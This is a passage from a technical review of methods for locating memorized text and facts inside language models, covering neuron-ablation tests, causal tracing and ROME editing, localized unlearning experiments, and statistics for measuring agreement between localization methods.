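| Integrated gradients | 0.6 / 87.7 | 0 / 95.5 | 0 / 64.5 | 100 / 63.1 |
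| Activation size | 0 / 87.4 | 0 / 96.4 | 0 / 58.9 | 100 / 63.2 |
| BalancedSubnet | 0.1 / 96.1 | 0 / 96.8 | 0 / 57.2 | 0 / 71.9 |

Every method removed all the noisy sequences, so the third column compares the methods at equal forgetting. Among the five neuron methods, Zero-Out did the least damage in that column, followed by activation size, and Hard Concrete did the most. This order is almost the reverse of Chang's ranking. In the second column, Zero-Out removed almost nothing and Hard Concrete did very well. None of the five neuron methods removed the backdoor from the language model.

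Sakarvadia and colleagues developed BalancedSubnet themselves. It trains a mask over individual weights, with one term that raises the loss on the memorized sequences and another that keeps it low on other data. This gives it an obvious advantage in a test that measures both.

They also tested several of the methods on Chang's memorized texts. This time they measured how much the Pythia models still recited word for word and compared that with the models' perplexity on other text.

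| Method | Pythia 2.8B: still memorized | Pythia 2.8B: perplexity | Pythia 6.9B: still memorized | Pythia 6.9B: perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing removed | 53.5% | 22.0 | 89.3% | 19.5 |
| Hard Concrete | 8.7% | 31.8 | 13.7% | 27.0 |
| Slimming | 31.9% | 23.2 | 58.0% | 20.1 |
| Activation size | 8.9% | 27.9 | 7.1% | 25.5 |
| Subnet | 9.9% | 30.1 | 3.2% | 29.4 |
| BalancedSubnet | 9.1% | 23.0 | 6.5% | 22.7 |

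On the smaller model, every method except Slimming left between 8.7% and 9.9% of the texts memorized, so we can compare them at nearly equal forgetting. Activation size did less damage than Hard Concrete on that model and was better on both measures on the larger one. Subnet, which is BalancedSubnet without the term that protects other data, did worse than activation size on the smaller model. The protective term therefore seems to matter more than the switch from neurons to individual weights, although Sakarvadia and colleagues emphasize that weight-level methods did better overall.

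This result contradicts DEL less directly than it seems to. Training a Hard Concrete mask took 58 seconds on the larger model, about as long as Chang's version needs for one text, so the mask must have covered the whole set of texts at once. Such a mask can select neurons that many memorized texts share, which a search for a single text should avoid. The test also measured damage by perplexity on ordinary text, so it didn't penalize a method for confusing one memorized text with another.

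The two Pythia models also started from very different levels of memorization. Some texts are missing because Chang and colleagues allowed small errors when they collected the texts, while Sakarvadia and colleagues required an exact match. The smaller model's version may also matter, because the code that Chang and colleagues published loads an early release of Pythia 2.8B ("v0") and the later study may have used another. Exact matching can also depend on the hardware. Eichin and colleagues couldn't reproduce 10% to 20% of the texts listed as memorized by Pythia models in an earlier search, probably because of small numerical differences.

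### Whether the planted weights are the true location

INJ counts every vector that training could change as part of the true location, though Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of these vectors may not contribute to the memory. Planting one sentence in 0.1% of GPT-2 XL's vectors lets training adjust about 490,000 numbers, and using 1% lets it adjust ten times as many.

Some of these vectors will probably hardly be used. The gradient of the loss L for a neuron's output vector is

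∂L/∂v_i = Σ_t h_{i,t} ∂L/∂o_t

where o_t is the FFN's output at token t. If the neuron is nearly silent on the sentence, h_{i,t} is close to zero throughout, so the gradient is small. An optimizer that rescales small gradients may still change the vector, but the change has little effect because the model multiplies it by the same small activation. A method that leaves out such a neuron is right about the model and still loses recall.

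One could measure each planted vector's contribution by restoring its original value and recording how much the loss on the sentence rises. Recall could then give more weight to vectors with larger effects. It would be best to restore groups of vectors as well, because some may duplicate each other.

Restoring the original vector is also a better reference state for INJ than zero. If v_i is the vector before planting and v_i′ the vector after it, setting the neuron to zero removes

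h_i v_i′ = h_i v_i + h_i (v_i′ − v_i)

The first term was there before planting, which added the second. Suppose an unplanted neuron adds 3 to the logit of the right token because it always promotes nouns, and planting has raised another neuron's contribution from 0 to 1. Ranking neurons by the effect of setting them to zero puts the noun neuron first, which is correct as a measure of what the prediction now depends on. INJ counts this as an error because it tests whether a method finds where training stored the new sentence. A method can therefore have low recall because it measures something else, even if it measures that well.

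Zero ablation causes a related problem in DEL. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 5 on ordinary text and is 5.2 on the target. Setting it to zero removes 5.2, including a nearly constant contribution that later layers may rely on for every text. Setting it to its average removes only 0.2, the part that distinguishes the target. Zeroing neurons like this may cause some of the damage to other texts seen in DEL.

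Zero ablation also suits four of the five methods, which use zero as the reference state when they select neurons. The fifth, activation size, doesn't use a reference state, but it would give the neuron in this example a high score because the neuron's activation is large.

### How planted memories differ from natural ones

The sentences in INJ are ordinary English, but the model learns them in an unusual way. Training covers one sentence at a time and changes only the output vectors of randomly chosen neurons across all layers. In normal training, a text can change any weight, and the model trains on other texts before and after it.

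Eichin and colleagues found that the effect of this other training varies with how often a memorized text occurs in Pythia's training data. For texts that occur more than five times, updates from other data tended to counteract memorization, so the model apparently needed repetition to retain them. Texts that occur at most five times were mostly unaffected. INJ reproduces neither case because training stops as soon as the model has memorized the sentence.

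They also found that the lower layers were the most involved in memorizing and forgetting, and that both attention layers and FFNs took part. INJ puts no more of a sentence in the lower layers than in the upper ones, so its recall figures can't show whether a method would find a memory concentrated in the lower layers. DEL uses naturally memorized text, but it leaves out the bottom layer and all the attention layers.

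*Memorization Sinks* compared two kinds of planted text in a GPT-2-style model with 344 million parameters. In training, the model saw 20,000 children's stories once and 100 stories 128 times. In a second version, the repeated stories had random token sequences attached. Memorization researchers often use such sequences, called canaries, because no model would produce them by chance.

Removing repeated natural stories damaged the model more than removing canaries did, both with Hard Concrete and with integrated gradients. The difference was larger for integrated gradients, which was very effective on canaries but much less effective on natural stories. A method that looks precise on planted nonsense can therefore be less precise on text that resembles the rest of the training data.

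The experiment is an extreme case, however, because the 100 repeated stories account for 12,800 of the 32,800 stories shown in training, or 39%. The model must have learned much of its general English from them, so it isn't surprising that removing them harms the model. A single repeated text makes up a far smaller share of a large model's training data.

*Memorization Sinks* also gives a theoretical reason for the overlap. Suppose an input has two features, one common to all stories and one unique to the repeated story, and both have a value of 1. To raise the output by 1, training could raise the unique feature's weight by 1, or both weights by 0.5. Gradient descent from zero raises both, because they get the same gradient and the sum of squared changes is smaller (0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 instead of 1). Removing the memory then affects a weight that every story uses. Further training on other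 stories would push this shared weight back, so the argument depends on how strongly the other data constrains that weight. The paper's proof applies to a two-layer linear network under several assumptions.

### Fixing the location during training

Some newer methods plant knowledge while the model is learning everything else, which is closer to natural memorization than INJ is. These methods are meant to make the knowledge easy to remove later, but they also produce models in which researchers know where at least part of that knowledge is stored.

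Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, lets selected training data update only selected parts of the model. *Memorization Sinks* tested a version in which repeated stories could change only the FFN weights of "memorization neurons", while all other stories could change only those of the remaining FFN neurons. The model was worse at ordinary stories than a normally trained one, probably because the remaining neurons couldn't learn from the repeated stories. Removing the memorization neurons made it worse still, and the harm from removing them grew as training went on.

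The general neurons depend on the memorization neurons because both contribute to the same output. Suppose the right output for an ordinary story is 1, and the memorization neurons contribute 0.2. Training then adjusts the general neurons until they contribute 0.8. Removing the memorization neurons leaves an output of 0.8, although general neurons trained without them would have learned to produce 1.

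In a deletion test, even if a method finds exactly the neurons that hold a memory, removing them can hurt the model's performance on other texts because the rest of the model has adapted to their presence. So the damage Hard Concrete does in DEL is not enough to show that it selected the wrong neurons. INJ doesn't have this problem because the rest of the model stays frozen while the text is planted.

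Restricting gradients also doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is stored only in the intended parameters. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares ways of training target knowledge into designated parameters. It notes that gradient routing, as Cloud and colleagues used it, zeroes activation gradients but doesn't block updates to the matrix V, which holds the FFN's output vectors. This follows from the equation for ∂L/∂v_i above, which contains the activation h_i but not its gradient. A neuron meant to be closed to the target knowledge can therefore still learn to write it into the residual stream.

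SGTM, the method proposed in *Beyond Data Filtering*, gave a better trade-off between removing the target knowledge and keeping the rest. Gradient routing achieved about the same trade-off as a weak filter on the training data, but needed much more computation. At the end of training, its losses on both kinds of knowledge were about the same as the filtered model's after 20% of training.

*Memorization Sinks* is named after a method that lets most neurons learn from all the training text. In the small model, 70% of the FFN neurons are active for every story, and the other 30% form a pool of "sink" neurons. An identifier attached to each story determines which 30% of the pool are active when the model trains on it. The same sinks are active each time a story repeats, and other stories change them less often, so details specific to that story can build up there. The rest of the model also learns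 to work with different sinks, or without them.

Removing all the sinks after training left the model about as good at predicting new stories as a normally trained one. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from nearly zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that had never memorized them. In larger models, with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. So the sinks hold much of the memorized text, but the shared neurons still hold a substantial part. The method also depends on consistent identifiers. It still worked when 10% of the repetitions had the wrong identifier, but it worked much less well at 50%.

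*Memorization Sinks* ran Hard Concrete and integrated gradients only on normally trained models. It would be worth running them on a model with sinks to see whether they find the ones assigned to each story, but two details of the design make this test harder than INJ. First, any two stories share about 30% of their sinks if the assignments are independent, so a story's sinks don't belong to it alone. Second, the tester has to choose which sinks to leave on. Leaving them all on puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. If only the story's own sinks are on, the method can rule out the others because they are inactive. About 11% of the active neurons are then sinks, so random selection among them would be right about one time in nine.

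## Editing and unlearning as tests of location

If certain weights store a fact, changing them should change what the model says about it, so many researchers check a location by editing it. Meng and colleagues tested their causal tracing results with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method that rewrites one fact by changing the output matrix V of a single FFN. ROME worked well in the middle layers, where tracing had shown the strongest FFN effects. But a successful edit supports a location only if the same edit would have worked less well elsewhere.

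### Causal tracing and the best layer to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They used 652 facts from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each fact with a false answer for the model to learn. For each fact, they traced the FFN outputs in windows of five layers and also ran ROME at nine different layers. They measured an edit's success by the rewrite score

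(P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

where P is the probability of the false answer. If tracing shows where to edit, the score should be higher at layers with a larger tracing effect. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score and the tracing effect explained 1.6%. Using both explained 94.8%.

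The edited layer explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's rewrite score, but most of that figure probably reflects the failure of edits at layer 28, the last layer. The average score was above 96% at every other layer, which also left tracing little variation to explain. The other scores are more informative. For success on paraphrased prompts, the layer explained 28% of the variance and tracing added 2.4 percentage points. For leaving facts about similar subjects unchanged, the layer explained only 1.1% and tracing added 0.5 points. Tracing therefore predicts editing success poorly on every score, and the layer predicts it well only for the original wording.

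Hase and colleagues got similar results with a second dataset, with GPT-2 XL, and with a localization method that sets FFN outputs to zero. They also looked at 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, since edits outside those layers should be most likely to fail for such facts. For these facts, tracing explained only 0.2 percentage points more of the variance in edit success than the choice of layer alone.

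### Why an edit can succeed in the wrong place

A simplified version of ROME's update shows how this can happen. Let k be the FFN's hidden vector at the last token of "Ireland", and u the change in the FFN's output that would make the model answer "Cork". The update

V′ = V + u kᵀ / (k · k)

gives V′k = Vk + u, as intended. For another prompt with hidden vector k₂, the output changes by u (k · k₂)/(k · k), which is small if the two vectors point in very different directions. (The real method also uses statistics from a large sample of text to protect other facts.) None of this requires V to have held anything about Dublin. The layer only needs a hidden vector that is distinctive for Ireland, and later layers that carry the change through to the answer.

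Suppose layer 15 adds 4 to the logit of "Dublin", the original answer, and an edit at layer 6 adds 10 to the logit of "Cork". The model now answers "Cork", but layer 15 may still be adding 4 to "Dublin". Hase and colleagues suggest that edits override stored information in this way, and that many layers could store a fact although only some of them do. They find this surprising because later layers need the right input from earlier ones.

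They also argue that tracing measures where the model carries information about a subject while it processes a prompt, whereas editing measures which weights are best to change. To bring the two closer together, they tried four other editing tasks. The table shows how much of the variance in the rewrite score the layer explains, and how many percentage points tracing adds, for ROME and for ordinary fine-tuning of five neighbouring layers.

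| Editing task | ROME: layer | ROME: tracing adds | Fine-tuning: layer | Fine-tuning: tracing adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teach a false answer | 94.7% | 0.1 | 77.5% | 0.2 |
| Restore the answer given when the subject is noisy | 29.4% | 1.5 | 75.1% | 0.1 |
| Make the true answer less likely | 85.7% | 0.0 | 69.8% | 0.2 |
| Make the true answer more likely | 88.0% | 0.0 | 42.4% | 1.1 |
| Produce the true answer despite a noisy subject | 42.2% | 0.3 | 63.4% | 3.2 |

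The last task is the most similar to causal tracing, since it uses the same noisy input and also raises the probability of the true answer. Tracing helps most there, but it adds only 3.2 points, and always editing an early-to-middle layer works better than using the tracing result to choose a layer for each fact.

Hase and colleagues tuned the editing methods only at layer 6 of GPT-J, so some of the differences between layers may come from settings that suit layer 6. But tracing also fails to predict which facts are easier to edit within a layer, where the settings are the same. The results don't show that tracing is wrong about where information flows, and ROME works better on average at the subject's last token, which tracing had highlighted.

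### Scores for choosing weights to update

Machine unlearning aims to remove specified information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Researchers usually fine-tune the model to lose a *forget set* and use a *retain set* to check or protect everything else. Localized unlearning restricts the updates to selected weights, so it needs a score for how important each weight is.

The simplest such score is gradient saliency, the size |∂L/∂θ_j| of the gradient of the loss L with respect to weight θ_j. *SIMU* (2025) traces a version of it to work on vision models. A neuron can be scored by the length of the gradient with respect to its whole output vector v_i. By the gradient equation from the planting test, this length is |h_i| ‖∂L/∂o‖ at a single token position, where o is the FFN's output. The second factor is the same for all neurons in a layer, so gradient saliency ranks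 them only by activation size, regardless of what they write into the residual stream. Over several tokens the ranking can differ, because the gradients at different positions can add up or cancel.

Multiplying each weight by its gradient avoids this problem. Summed over a neuron's output vector, the products give

v_i · ∂L/∂v_i = h_i (v_i · ∂L/∂o) = h_i ∂L/∂h_i

which is the neuron's attribution-patching score with zero as the reference state, apart from the sign. WAGLE, an unlearning method from 2024, adds a term for the retain set. If f_j and r_j are the gradients of the forget and retain losses for weight θ_j, its score is

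θ_j f_j − r_j f_j / γ = (θ_j − r_j/γ) f_j

where γ is an estimate of the retain loss's average curvature. The bracket is roughly where one step of training on the retain set would move the weight. WAGLE therefore scores the weight at that value instead of its current one.

MemFlex, also from 2024, selects components using two conditions instead of a ranking. It replaces the answers in the forget set with random ones and computes the gradient, then does the same for the retain set. A component qualifies if its forget gradient is large and points in a sufficiently different direction from its retain gradient. *CoME* (2025) selects the weights that an unlearning update would change most, so its score measures where the update acts rather than where the model stores knowledge.

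Some unlearning methods draw on work that locates facts and memorized data. *SIMU* describes a 2023 method that integrates each neuron's gradients to find neurons that recall the forget set, much as Dai and colleagues did for facts. *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* uses ideas about where a network memorizes an example to select critical weights, then fine-tunes only those weights on the retain set. It reports better trade-offs between unlearning and accuracy than earlier selection strategies.

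*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compares the locations found by causal tracing and attribution patching with one derived from how the model looks up facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. Its hypothesis is that changing the lookup should be more robust than changing the later components that extract the answer, because someone might find another way to extract information that is still in the residual stream.

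### Unlearning in the right place and the wrong place

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) compared three selection methods with random selection. They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, and made the models forget 10% of them. Each method selected about 10% of all FFN output vectors. WAGLE normally scores single weights, so Lee and colleagues averaged its scores over each vector. MemFlex normally selects modules of added LoRA matrices, so they set its thresholds to select about 10% of the vectors instead. The third method was the activation score from Chang and colleagues, normalized within each layer so that it could rank neurons across layers.

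To avoid comparing methods at different levels of forgetting, Lee and colleagues mixed the original weights with the unlearned ones in steps of 5% and measured forgetting and retention at each step. The first measure in the table is the area under the resulting curve. The second is how well the model has forgotten when its general performance has dropped to 95% of the original. Higher values are better for both measures, so −14 is better than −16.

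| Vectors selected by | Llama-3.1 8B: area | Llama-3.1 8B: forgetting at 95% | OLMo-2 7B: area | OLMo-2 7B: forgetting at 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activation size | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random selection did best in every column, although its lead over WAGLE in the first column is within the variation between random seeds. The adaptation to vectors doesn't fully explain WAGLE's result, because random selection also did better on both measures when Lee and colleagues selected single weights, as WAGLE was designed to do. However, that version updates 80% of the weights, so the random and selected sets largely overlap.

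Lee and colleagues planted the forget set in a known region to rule out the possibility that the selection methods had found the wrong vectors. They first trained a model on the retain set alone, then trained a random 10% of its FFN output vectors on the forget set. They then tried to unlearn the forget set by updating either those vectors or a different 10%. The table shows the area under the curve for four unlearning objectives, averaged over five seeds.

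| What the objective does | Llama: true region | Llama: other region | OLMo: true region | OLMo: other region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowers the answer's probability, mainly for confident tokens (WGA) | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| Lowers it relative to the original model (NPO) | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| Favours "I don't know" over the answer (DPO) | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
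| Pushes hidden states in a random direction (RMU) | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The true region does better in four of the eight comparisons, and none of the differences are statistically significant. Lee and colleagues then trained each FFN's output to match the output from the model that had never seen the forget set. The other region could reproduce those outputs about as well as the true one. They conclude that effective unlearning doesn't require updating one particular set of weights.

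This makes sense because an FFN's output is a sum. Suppose planting has added a vector c to the output at one token position. Changing the output vector of an active neuron elsewhere in the layer by −c/h_i can cancel it. Cancelling the additions for hundreds of answers at once is harder, but 10% of Llama's output vectors contain about 188 million weights, and the forget set has only 400 questions. Location might matter more if unlearning could change far fewer weights.

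*Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compares ten selection methods with a much smaller budget of about six million FFN output weights, or roughly 0.3% of those in Llama-3 8B. Random selection still beat seven of the other nine methods, including WAGLE, MemFlex and activation size, with both objectives tested.

Qian and colleagues also planted facts in known places, either in a model's ordinary weights or in added LoRA matrices. They could identify the place accurately, with a randomly chosen true location scoring higher than a false one about 98% of the time. But the true location was the better place to unlearn for only 17 of the 36 facts, because updating the LoRA matrices worked better for 35 of the 36. If half of the facts were in each place and one place was almost always better to edit, the true location would be expected to be the better one about half the time.

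### Cancelled or erased

If an update in another region only cancels the planted information, the original weights still contain it, and further training might bring it back. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues tested this in *LACUNA* (2026). They planted personal details of invented people, such as email addresses, in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They split the people into six groups, and each group's data could update only its own random 5% of the weights. Ordinary text in the same training could update all the weights. The unlearning methods then had to remove the details of three groups and keep those of the other three.

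Boglioni and colleagues scored each method on whether it changed the weights that held the forget set more than other weights, with 0.5 as chance level. On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, a variant of the NPO objective that can update all weights, scored highest of three existing methods, at 0.515. It still removed the addresses almost as effectively as OracleGrad, a fourth method that could update only the weights that held them. Good forgetting therefore didn't require targeting the right weights, as in Lee's experiment.

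To test whether the information could resurface, the unlearned models were fine-tuned on other people's details and then asked about each forgotten person 200 times. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, SimNPO leaked somewhat more, and MemFlex and AlphaEdit, the two methods that target specific components, leaked many. But for phone and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO was as resistant as OracleGrad.

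This is evidence that precise updates erase more thoroughly, but it doesn't isolate the effect of location. OracleGrad differs from the other methods in both training objective and region, and the comparison doesn't include the same objective applied to random weights. Lee and colleagues included that control but didn't try to recover the forgotten answers. Combining the two designs would show whether the right location matters for erasing information even when it doesn't affect the model's immediate answers.

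### Locations found before further training

Editing and unlearning also change the model in which the location was found. *Navigating by Old Maps* examines whether a location found before fine-tuning is still valid afterwards. The experiments track circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama-3 8B, using the individual weight matrices of attention heads and FFNs as components. They measure the distance between two circuits as the total change in the causal effects of their connections.

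When all weights could change, the circuits moved even for tasks the model already did well. Attention components moved considerably more than FFN components. For arithmetic, updating only the 800 components in the original circuit worked better than updating everything, but not clearly better than updating 800 random components with the same mix of attention and FFN matrices. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from updating fewer weights.

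The paper also compares the three strategies for unlearning biological knowledge and induction, the copying skill that relies mainly on attention heads. The table shows the error rate on the target, where a higher rate means more forgetting, and the accuracy on unrelated science questions.

| Components updated | Biology: forgotten | Biology: retained | Induction: forgotten | Induction: retained |
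| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 68.5% | 46.7% | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Random | 71.6% | 44.1% | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Located | 73.6% | 45.7% | 95.5% | 36.7% |

Located components beat random ones on both measures for biology, while for induction the difference is very small. *Navigating by Old Maps* calls the better results on factual tasks an "illusion of effectiveness" because they depend on FFN components moving slowly. But if the goal is to locate facts, slow movement helps, since the location stays valid for longer. However, the advantage over random components is only about two points, and the table gives representative runs without the spread between seeds.

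Using the circuit from a model that had already undergone unrestricted fine-tuning worked much better for arithmetic. This suggests that outdated locations were part of the problem, but it has little practical benefit if the training must be completed to find the location. Revising the location within one unlearning run seems to matter less. Qian and colleagues allowed up to 10% of their selected weight groups to change partway through, and the median improvement in their main test was close to zero.

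### What an editing comparison needs

An editing experiment can support a claim about where knowledge is located only if the update rule, the number of weights edited and the tuning effort are the same at every site. It also needs several random sites for comparison, matched to the located ones by layer and component type.

The editing task also has to be difficult enough for success rates to differ between sites. ROME succeeded almost everywhere in GPT-J, so its success rate couldn't distinguish between layers. One solution is to limit the size of the change, ‖V′ − V‖, and lower the limit until edits begin to fail. A smaller change might be enough at a site that holds the fact.

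Success on the original prompt isn't enough to evaluate an edit, so researchers also have to test other wordings and other facts. For unlearning, they should compare sites at equal retention or across the whole trade-off between forgetting and retention, then try to recover the information.

The results should also cover several kinds of information and several seeds. On three kinds of personal data from LACUNA, Qian and colleagues' method finished 0.01 points ahead of another selection method. It finished 0.86 points behind with new seeds, and 7.1 points behind when they added birth cities to the original comparison.

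Finally, each fact needs testing at sites found for other facts. Suppose edits at the site found for a fact about Ireland succeed 95% of the time for that fact and 97% for a fact about Japan, while edits at the Japanese fact's site succeed 90% and 92% of the time, respectively. The Irish fact's site is five points better for both facts, so it is just a better place to edit. A fact's location matters only if editing at its own site gives it an advantage that other facts don't get there.

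## Measuring agreement between methods

Editing tests one location at a time. Researchers can also run several localization methods on the same fact and check whether they select the same neurons. How closely the methods seem to agree depends on the measure, how many neurons each method may select, and how much overlap would occur by chance.

### Overlap and the Jaccard index

The simplest measure is |A ∩ B|, the number of neurons that two selections A and B have in common. Larger selections tend to share more neurons, so researchers usually divide this number by something. Dividing by the size of the smaller selection gives the fraction of it that also appears in the larger one. Dividing by the number of neurons in at least one of the two selections gives the Jaccard index:

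J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) compares two selections from the 3,072 neurons in the last FFN of GPT-2 small. One contained the 20 neurons with the highest integrated-gradients scores for a prompt, and the other was a fixed group of 27 neurons that Balogh had identified by other means. On average, they shared 7.3 neurons. That is 37% of the smaller selection, but the Jaccard index is only 7.3 / (20 + 27 − 7.3) = 0.18. Even if the larger selection had contained all 20 neurons, the index would have been 0.74, because it is also lower when the selections differ in size.

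The Jaccard index, J, is easy to misread as the fraction of members that two selections share. For selections of equal size, that fraction is 2J/(1 + J). In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared integrated gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a prediction's score backwards through the network and divides it among the components. They scored single rows of the weight matrices in attention blocks and FFNs to find those that affect whether a model refuses harmful requests. The top 1% of rows from the two methods had a Jaccard index of 3% to 6%, which the paper explains as 3 to 6 shared rows out of every 100, but the actual number is about 6 to 11.

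Larger budgets also raise the index. If two methods each select a fraction p of all components at random, the expected index is about p/(2 − p), which is 0.005 for p = 1%, 0.18 for p = 30% and 0.82 for p = 90%. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) shows the same effect with words instead of neurons. The overlap between the words that mattered for two different tasks exceeded 0.8 when the selections included most of the text.

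When Eswar and colleagues selected 30% of rows for their importance to ordinary text, the average index among their attribution methods was 0.63 to 0.68. This agreement is higher than 3% to 6% but weaker relative to chance, at less than four times the chance level compared with 6 to 12 times. The average at 30% also includes a third ranking made by combining the other two, which is bound to resemble them.

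### Overlap expected by chance

Suppose B is a random selection from N neurons. Each neuron in A then has a probability of |B|/N of also being in B. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of shared neurons:

E = |A| |B| / N

Random selections of 20 and 27 neurons from 3,072 would share an average of 20 × 27 / 3,072 = 0.18 neurons. They would share none 84% of the time, exactly one 15% of the time, and two or more about 1% of the time. An average overlap of 7.3 neurons is about 42 times the number expected by chance, although Balogh gives 36.5, apparently after rounding 0.18 up to 0.2.

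Such ratios are hard to compare across budgets, because two methods that each select half of all neurons can never exceed twice the chance level. A chance-corrected overlap avoids this:

(|A ∩ B| − E) / (min(|A|, |B|) − E)

The chance-corrected overlap is 0 if the overlap is at chance level and 1 if one selection contains the other. Here the observed overlap is 7.3, the overlap expected by chance is 0.18, and the maximum possible is 20, so the corrected value is (7.3 − 0.18) / (20 − 0.18) = 0.36.

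If methods favour certain layers, we should compute chance separately for each layer l and add up the results:

E = Σ_l |A_l| |B_l| / N_l

GPT-2 small has 12 layers and 36,864 FFN neurons. If two methods each select 120 neurons at random from the whole model, they share 0.4 on average. If both select their 120 at random from the last layer, they share 4.7 on average. Compared with 0.4, this would look like strong agreement on neurons, although the methods agree only on the layer. If every layer contributes the same number of neurons, as with a per-layer budget, calculating the expected overlap layer by layer gives the same result as calculating it over the whole model.

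Methods can also favour the same neurons within a layer, for example because those neurons are active on every prompt. Comparing one method's neurons for one fact with the other method's neurons for a different fact reveals this. Suppose two methods each select 20 neurons for the capital of Ireland, and 8 are the same. If 7 of the first method's neurons for Ireland are also among the second method's neurons for Japan, nearly all of the agreement comes from neurons that respond to any question about capitals.

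### Rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation compares complete rankings, so it doesn't need a budget. If d_i is the difference between neuron i's ranks under two methods, and the rankings of n neurons contain no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's τ looks at pairs of neurons instead. If the methods put C pairs in the same order and D pairs in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

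Both measures run from −1 to 1, with values near 0 for unrelated rankings. They weight every neuron equally, although only a few matter for a given fact. Suppose two methods rank 3,072 neurons identically, except that each method's top 20 are in places 21 to 40 of the other's ranking. Then ρ is 0.999997, even though the two top-20 sets share no neurons. If the methods instead agree exactly on the top 20 and rank the rest randomly, ρ is about 0.02.

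Computing ρ for the top neurons alone doesn't solve this, because two top-20 lists usually contain different neurons and the formula needs a rank for each neuron in both lists. Rank-biased overlap can handle such lists. If A_d and B_d are the first d neurons in each ranking,

RBO = (1 − p) Σ_d p^(d−1) |A_d ∩ B_d| / d

The number p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight decreases down the list. With p = 0.9, the first ten places account for about 86% of the result. There is no right value of p, and when p is low, one or two neurons can determine the result.

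Schoenegger and Roth used all three measures to compare training-data attribution methods. For each measure, they arranged the methods in a tree by similarity, then checked how well the trees matched. The trees from the three ranking measures correlated with each other at only about 0.57 to 0.61. Trees based on how similarly the methods represent the training examples matched them much less closely, with correlations of about 0.02 to 0.30. Two methods can therefore look closely related on one measure and unrelated on another.

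### Agreement on layers

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared causal tracing with gradient attribution and knockout in LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. Gradient attribution multiplies each FFN's output vector by the gradient of the answer's log-probability. Knockout sets FFN outputs to zero and measures how far the log-probability falls. Tracing and knockout changed ten neighbouring layers at a time, and the study combined single-layer attribution scores over the same windows. The table shows Spearman correlations with tracing at the subject's last token.

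| Compared with causal tracing | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient attribution | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Knockout | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Success of edits | 0.98 | 0.33 |

The last row uses four-layer windows and a different set of facts. In Dream, edits worked well over a much wider range of layers than tracing had highlighted. The low correlation may exaggerate this mismatch, because tiny differences determine the ranks of windows with nearly equal success.

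Overlap between windows partly explains the high correlations between methods. Neighbouring ten-layer windows share nine layers, so their scores are usually similar. LLaDA has 32 layers, which give 23 complete windows, but only three windows fit without overlapping. Under a standard correction for overlapping averages, the 23 windows are equivalent to about four independent measurements. With so few measurements, even unrelated curves often correlate strongly by chance.

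Averaging over windows of layers also hides differences between methods. Suppose each method's layer scores combine a slow trend that both methods share with independent random variation of equal variance. Layer by layer, the scores correlate at 0.5. Averaging over ten layers barely changes the trend but divides the random variance by ten, so the correlation rises to 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.91. A correlation of 0.90 for windows is therefore compatible with much weaker agreement on single layers. To get a fairer baseline, one could shift one method's curve along the layers and recompute the correlation. The shifted curve is just as smooth, so the results show how high ρ can get when the peaks don't coincide.

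Two methods can agree perfectly on layers without agreeing on neurons. If each picks 20 neurons at random from the same layer of 3,072, there is an 88% chance that they have no neuron in common.

Methods can also disagree about layers. Chun and Hur, in *Comparative Analysis of Techniques for Locating Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, applied integrated gradients and causal tracing to GPT-2 XL. Integrated gradients pointed to early layers and causal tracing to middle ones. But they computed integrated gradients for single layers and tracing effects for ten-layer windows, so the methods may disagree partly because of this difference in resolution. Chun and Hur then ran ROME at layer 1, chosen using integrated gradients, and at layer 17, chosen using causal tracing. Edits succeeded about 66% of the time at layer 1 and almost always at layer 17. This makes layer 17 the better place to edit,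 but doesn't show which method was right about where the knowledge is.

### Locating memorized labels

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, compared four methods on memorized labels rather than facts. They gave 15% of the training examples in 12 classification tasks a wrong label, then fine-tuned four 12-layer models until the models had memorized these labels. They looked for the responsible layers in four ways:

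- Layer swapping replaces layers with those from a model trained on the correct labels, and measures how many wrong labels the model forgets.
- Layer retraining resets layers to their state before fine-tuning and retrains them on the correctly labelled examples, with all other layers frozen.
- Forgetting gradients measure how strongly the loss on the wrong labels pulls on each layer's weights when the aim is to forget them.
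- Probing trains a classifier on each layer to detect which examples have a wrong label, and scores the layer by the improvement over the layer below.

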